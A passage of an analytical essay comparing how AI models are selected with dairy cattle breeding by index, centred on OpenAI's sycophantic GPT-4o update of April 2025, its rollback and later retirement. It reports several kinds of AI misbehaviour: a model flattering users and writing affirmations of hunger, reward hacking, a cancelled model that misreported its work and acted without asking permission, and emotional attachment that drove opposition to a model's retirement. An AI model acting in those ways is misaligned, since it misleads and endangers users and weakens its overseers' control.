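A legally required wait would also address the commercial pressure on owners not to refuse. The Straits Times notes that Anthropic's 14-day wait is far shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone, and links the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. A company that is alone in waiting 90 days may lose customers to one that doesn't, but a law would hold back its domestic competitors equally. Foreign developers could still gain ground, which is one reason Amodei also wants tight controls on exports to China.

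The proposed law would apply only to new models from companies at or near the frontier. While a developer waited 90 days, the customer-service firm could replace its agent 90 times without changing the model.

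## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and its reversal

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, to all users of the chatbot, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI then published two accounts of what had gone wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add details in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

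GPT-4o mostly held conversations, so it was simpler than many agents. But OpenAI was in much the same position as the customer-service manager, because tests ranked the candidates and people then approved the winner.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases the version of GPT-4o that staff call GG |
| 24–25 April | It replaces GG with a version called HH |
| 26–27 April | Staff monitor early use while complaints spread. Late on the 27th, they change the system prompt |
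| 28 April | They begin a full return to GG, which takes about 24 hours |
| 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first account |
| 2 May | It publishes its second account |

### How the new version won approval

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

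Changes that are harmless on their own can add up to a harmful one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer −1 and users' ratings score it +2. If the ratings carry 20% of the weight, the answer's total is −0.4, so training discourages flattery. A change that raises their weight to 30% brings the total to −0.1, and training still discourages flattery. A second change of the same size raises the weight to 40% and the total to +0.2, so training now encourages flattery.

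Engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them down to the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. HH generally did well in these offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the candidates. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. This return rate had become an important measure at the company.

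None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged it. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users.

OpenAI also ran a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH seemed off. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI says that some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. If the employees are right, OpenAI knew about the trait and released the model anyway, whereas the company's account implies that it had only a vague warning to weigh against good scores.

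OpenAI says it decided to launch the update because users who tried the model had responded well, but it doesn't name who made the decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. OpenAI now says launching it was the wrong decision.

### What users saw, and what they got back

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon began posting examples of ChatGPT's flattery. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

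By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the system prompt that night, which quickly reduced the problem without changing the model. The full rollback took longer because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Free users had the old version by 29 April, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

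OpenAI described the restored version, GG, as more balanced. But Altman had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima, also reports that GG remained sycophantic.

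The value of OpenAI's refusal, like that of Romer and Rosenthal's voters, depended on the fallback. OpenAI could reject HH in a weekend, but the version it fell back on still flattered users, though more mildly. Removing that flattery too would have meant giving up other improvements that had arrived in the same version. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model for another hundred days.

### Changes to the approval process

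OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. In October 2025 it published the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which included results from new tests for emotional reliance.

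A later cancellation suggests that OpenAI's promise about blocking launches had some effect. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, attributes to safety concerns. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, explains that the model was less lazy than before, but also less honest about what it had done and more likely to push ahead without asking permission. At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress rather than to block launches.

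OpenAI also changed what it rewarded. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers for sycophancy and using that score in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

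The offline result alone would be weak evidence of a real improvement, because reward hacking could also explain it. But psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. This finding doesn't measure sycophancy, but it makes a real improvement more plausible.

### The users who wanted it back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a transition period and moved existing conversations to the new model. Many users objected. On 8 August, Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers (Willison 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). By 12 August all paying users could choose it again.

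*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from that period with the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, while ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. The protest extended beyond these posts, but they can't show what most users wanted.

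OpenAI kept a good deal of control even after giving way. Free users didn't get GPT-4o back. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that from September, ChatGPT could move a sensitive conversation to another model, regardless of which one the user had chosen.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates this at about 100,000 people. The share was low partly because OpenAI required users to pay at least $20 a month and select the model from a submenu for every new chat. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI also found the model's potential for harm hard to contain. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, but this time the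 company went ahead with the removal.

Some copies remained in use after the removal. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists an exception for business and education customers, who could use GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April. Developers could also still build on it, and some users tried to recreate their old chatbot that way. But the newest fixed version available to developers dated from November 2024, before both GG and HH.

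The August protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months, so users changed which model stayed in service. They probably also influenced later models, which may be the more lasting effect. OpenAI says that feedback from these users directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This can happen without the model planning it. Many of the protesters also wanted GPT-4o for ordinary reasons, such as creative work that they thought GPT-5 did less well.

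Users didn't all select for the same thing, either. The people in the A/B tests liked HH, the people who complained in April hated it, and the August protesters wanted a warm model back. These were probably mostly different people. But the same person can also enjoy one flattering answer and get tired of them after many, and OpenAI admits that it relied too much on short-term feedback.

### Whose selection was it?

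People at OpenAI decided to launch HH, withdraw it, restore GPT-4o and finally retire it. They could see the fault within days and had an earlier version to return to. When they changed the reward, they got a less sycophantic model in just over three months. This supports Boudry's view that people are still doing the breeding.

The launch fits the opposing view better. OpenAI would still have released HH if it had abolished human review and automatically released whichever candidate did best in the A/B tests, so the review fails the removal test for that decision. OpenAI's stated wish to avoid sycophancy also had too little effect, because no release test measured sycophancy and the new mix of rewards worked against that wish. The wish had much more effect once avoiding sycophancy became part of the score.

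The problem with the update came from a search guided by a slightly wrong target, the situation that Lo and Zhao model. In this case, though, correcting it took public complaints and a decision by the owner, rather than competition from a better-adapted lineage. Turnover contributed little, because OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, which gave staff time to examine each one.

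OpenAI got part of what it wanted from HH. Nobody asked for flattery, but the company did want people to return every day, and HH achieved that. In October 2025, Turley told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Such pressure can push OpenAI to reward something close to flattery, even if it controls its reward signals.

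### Traits that are harder to notice

HH's flattery was unusually easy to catch because it appeared in ordinary conversations, a single screenshot could show it, and hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. Rarer harms are much harder to detect. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, too few for the model's effect on them to noticeably change the average ratings.

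There were signs before HH. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine people who were hospitalised and three who died. These cases don't show how often the model caused the crisis, but OpenAI's release tests weren't designed to find such cases.

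We therefore can't judge from one well-documented reversal how often owners catch unwanted traits, because traits that nobody notices leave no such record. Even a harmless trait that OpenAI noticed took months to explain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the rise in its models' mentions of goblins. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word rose by 175%, which didn't seem alarming. Staff found the first clue to the cause only after another increase with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had launched by March.

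The habit came from a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers without the personality, probably in part because later training reused the models' own writing. GPT-5.5 had already started training when staff found the cause, so it had the habit too.

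Staff could count mentions of goblins by searching for the word, but they would find it much harder to measure how often a model was slightly too ready to agree that a user should quit a job.

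## Dairy cattle bred by a computed index

American dairy farmers have had a national index for ranking breeding animals since 1971. Most buy semen instead of keeping bulls, so one popular bull can have daughters in herds across the country. They choose bulls largely by rank on an index that adds up many predicted traits.

The main index, lifetime net merit, estimates how much extra profit a bull's average daughter will earn over her life. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) developed it, and USDA (2025) gives it as a weighted sum:

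$$M = \sum_i a_i u_i$$

Here u_i is how far the bull's daughters should differ from the breed's base in trait i, and a_i is the value in dollars of one unit of that trait. USDA works through an example bull with a net merit of $1,171:

| Trait | Prediction for daughters | Dollars per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfat | +114 pounds | 5.01 | $571 |
| Protein | +70 pounds | 3.33 | $233 |
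| Productive life (time in the herd) | +5.1 months | 30 | $153 |
| Body size | −1.49 points | −57 | $85 |
| Daughter pregnancy rate | −0.1 percentage points | 6 | −$0.60 |
| All other traits | | | About $130 |

The daughter pregnancy rate is the percentage of non-pregnant cows that become pregnant in each 21-day period. This bull's daughters should be slightly less fertile than the base, but that barely affects his rank because their milk is so rich.

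### Who sets the weights

USDA scientists derive the weights mainly from prices and costs. A pound of protein sells for $2.08 and takes $0.85 of feed to produce, and a cow has the equivalent of 2.7 full lactations, so the weight on protein is about $3.30. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), whose board represents breeders, semen companies and milk-recording organisations, approves the index and publishes the rankings. According to CDCB's *National Dairy Genetic Index Update, Base Change Set for April 2025*, its board approved the latest revision on 18 December 2024. Net merit has had ten versions since 1994, or a revision about every three and a half years.

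An individual farmer has much less say. Farmers can use a different official index if they sell milk for cheese, sell it for drinking, or graze their cows. But all three of these indexes have a correlation of at least 0.97 with net merit, so switching between them changes few purchases. A few large dairies write their own index.

The index has sometimes served farmers better than their own preferences. Breeders favoured large cows for many years, until research showed that the extra feed cost more than the extra size was worth. Since 2000, larger size has lowered a bull's score on the index. But USDA acknowledges that the index puts no monetary value on animal welfare, even though society may care about it.

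### More milk and fewer pregnancies

The 1971 index counted only milk and fat. Protein was added later that decade, and the national indexes included no other traits until 1994. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that annual milk yield per cow in Holsteins, the main American dairy breed, rose by 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 kg to 11,324 kg. By 2004, cows took about 30 days longer to conceive.

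Farming also changed over those 40 years, but a research herd at the University of Minnesota helps separate its effects from those of selection. The university kept one line of Holsteins unselected from 1964 and bred another for milk under the same conditions. The unselected line's yield and fertility stayed the same, while the selected line followed the national trends. This is strong evidence that selection for milk caused the decline in fertility, as a correlated response. Ma and colleagues also found signs of this effect in the cows' DNA. In regions changed by selection that contained fertility genes, variants that raised milk yield were especially likely to lower the pregnancy rate.

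Farmers saw their cows every day and knew which ones had failed to conceive. But a change of 30 days over 40 years averages only three-quarters of a day per year, which is easy to miss or to blame on feed or weather. National genetic evaluations also did not cover fertility until 2003, so even a worried farmer had no official ranking of bulls by their daughters' fertility.

Many farmers offered the trade in 1964 would probably have accepted it, even if breeding produced only half of the additional milk. At the prices in the 2025 index, 30 more days before pregnancy cost about $22.50 per lactation, plus the cost of extra inseminations and early culling. The additional milk is worth roughly $1,200 after feed costs.

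But they may not have needed to accept such a large decline. Scandinavian breeders have included fertility and health in their index for decades. While fertility fell globally between 1985 and 2005, it stayed fairly constant in the Norwegian Red breed, according to *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*. This resembles the changed-wish test, because owners with a different aim used the same kind of calculation and got different cows. The breeds and farms also differed, which weakens the comparison.

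### How the owners corrected the index

Longevity entered the national index in 1994, as productive life, and fertility entered in 2003, as the daughter pregnancy rate. Their shares of the total weight have changed a good deal since then:

| Version | Milk, fat and protein | Productive life | Daughter pregnancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 100% | None | None |
| 1994 | 74% | 20% | None |
| 2003 | 55% | 11% | 7% |
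| 2010 | 35% | 22% | 11% |
| 2025 | 39% | 12% | 3% |

In *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit*, VanRaden (2004) expected the 2003 revision of the index to speed up progress by 2%, worth $5 million a year nationally, which is a modest gain for an industry of this size.

Pregnancy rates began to recover around 2000, before the index gave fertility any weight of its own. Selection for longevity probably helped, because cows that don't conceive tend to leave the herd early. Guinan (2021), in *Changes in Genetic Trends and Herd Statistics for Dairy Cattle*, notes that a trend often takes about six years to turn after a trait enters an index, which fits the timing. The index explains only part of the recovery, because farmers also changed how they managed breeding. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that actual pregnancy rates rose faster than genetic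 merit for fertility, and gives part of the credit to programs that schedule insemination.

Breeders also had trouble measuring the recovery. In the official figures Guinan examined in 2021, genetic merit for fertility was still falling in most dairy breeds. CDCB began a thorough review of its fertility traits in 2024, partly because trends had moved in unexpected directions even though farmers were selecting heavily on those traits (McWhorter, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Young bulls' predicted fertility also tended to fall in later evaluations, when it should have risen about as often as it fell.

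CDCB (2026) explains that the old model didn't fully account for long-term changes in herd management. The new model accounts for how long each herd waits after calving before trying to breed its cows again, and it shows an upward trend. A breeder who trusted the old figures could have concluded that selection for fertility was failing when it was working. Adding a neglected trait to a score therefore helps only to the extent that the trait is measured well.

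The people who set the weights have a major advantage over the customer-service manager because USDA publishes the change it expects in every recorded trait if farmers select on the index. With the 2025 weights, it expects the daughter pregnancy rate to fall by only 0.2 percentage points per decade, and the conception rates of cows and heifers to rise by about two points each. The customer-service firm could make a similar forecast by measuring how its score correlates with refunds, call length and other traits it records. That forecast would leave out any trait the firm didn't record.

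### Choosing bulls before their daughters give milk

A bull gives no milk, so breeders used to wait years for his daughters' records before they could judge him with confidence. Genomic selection removed most of that wait. A laboratory reads tens of thousands of markers in a calf's DNA, and software adds up the markers' effects, which are estimated from animals with known performance. The first official genomic evaluations for American Holsteins came out in January 2009.

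Guinan reports that the fathers of Holstein bulls used to be about seven years old when their sons were born, and the mothers about four. After genomic selection began, both figures fell to about 2.5 years. They have probably fallen further since. *Generation intervals in the age of genomics*, in Hoard's Dairyman, describes 1.5-year intervals for sires as increasingly common, and Cole, in *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement*, thinks they are close to the biological limit.

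Annual genetic gain as much as doubled for production traits and as much as quadrupled for traits with low heritability, such as fertility and longevity. Faster turnover of generations therefore helped owners most with the traits they had neglected, once those traits were in the index. The increase was smaller in France. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) found that Holstein bulls there improved 33% faster per year while the generation interval halved. Each generation therefore gained only about two-thirds as much as before, perhaps because DNA predicts a young bull's merit less accurately than his daughters' records do.

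Farmers now use most bulls before seeing how their daughters perform. In 2021, 71% of artificial inseminations in American dairy herds used bulls with no daughters in milk, according to CDCB's *The Effect of Genomics*. Most Holstein bulls are also sons of heifers that had never calved and so had no milk records. A bull's first daughters usually start giving milk when he is nearly four. Hoard's Dairyman reports that two generations can pass in as little as two years and eight months, so a bull can have a grandson about a year before any of his daughters gives milk.

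The daughters' records still go into the national database and improve the estimates of each marker's effect, and Cole considers continued recording essential. But the records now serve more to correct the formula than to help breeders decide whether to use a particular bull.

### Rising inbreeding

An animal's inbreeding coefficient is the chance that its two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. Guinan found DNA-based averages of 12.64% for bulls and 8.82% for cows among Holsteins born in 2017, and described the rise as alarming. (A later version of the study gives 7.9% for cows, according to the dairy organisation Milk SA.) *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* used a different measure and found an increase from 12% in 2011 to 15% in 2016 among DNA-tested North American Holsteins.

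Inbreeding increases, though nobody selects for it, because the highest-ranked bulls are often related and shorter generations mean their descendants are mated with each other sooner. Net merit doesn't include inbreeding as a trait. USDA recommends that breeders use separate software to avoid mating close relatives, which helps an individual herd but can't do much once most available bulls are related. Guinan suggests penalising highly inbred bulls in the index.

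Competition makes inbreeding harder to fix than fertility was. A semen company that offered less closely related bulls would probably have to accept lower rankings for them, and could lose customers to its rivals. The harm from inbreeding is spread across the whole breed and mostly comes later, so no single company has much reason to act first. An index that penalised inbreeding would change the rankings for every company at once.

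### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

The owners' representatives noticed an unwanted trait, added it to the score and helped reverse the trend, as Boudry and Friederich's comparison with breeders would predict. But fertility entered the national index 32 years after the first version, and only because farms had recorded enough breedings and calvings to evaluate it. Owners who delegated less might not have acted sooner, because they too would have lacked information about which bulls to avoid.

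Those 32 years covered only about six generations of Holstein bulls. A nightly search would get through that many generations in a week. Much of the delay came from collecting records and agreeing on what to do with them, and faster breeding doesn't shorten that. A single firm could do that work far more quickly than a national industry, but probably not in a week.

Cattle breeding is still slow enough for its owners to keep up with it. The index is revised every three and a half years and a generation of bulls takes about 2.5 years, so fewer than two generations pass between versions. The customer-service firm would have to revise its score every other day to match that rate per generation.

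The dairy index also has no criteria beyond those in its formula. Anyone with the same predictions and weights will get the same ranking, so breeders can trace an unwanted result to a missing trait, a poor weight or a faulty measurement. If an AI judge favors effusive replies, it is applying a criterion that isn't in its instructions. Dairy breeding therefore provides no evidence about how well owners would notice such a preference or how quickly they would remove it.

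Dairy cows' fertility declined for decades, even though farmers saw their cows every day and lost money on every failed pregnancy. If such a visible problem could last that long, owners of AI agents have little reason to expect to notice rare faults just by using the agents. Once they know about a fault, however, they may be able to remove it much sooner than a breeder could.
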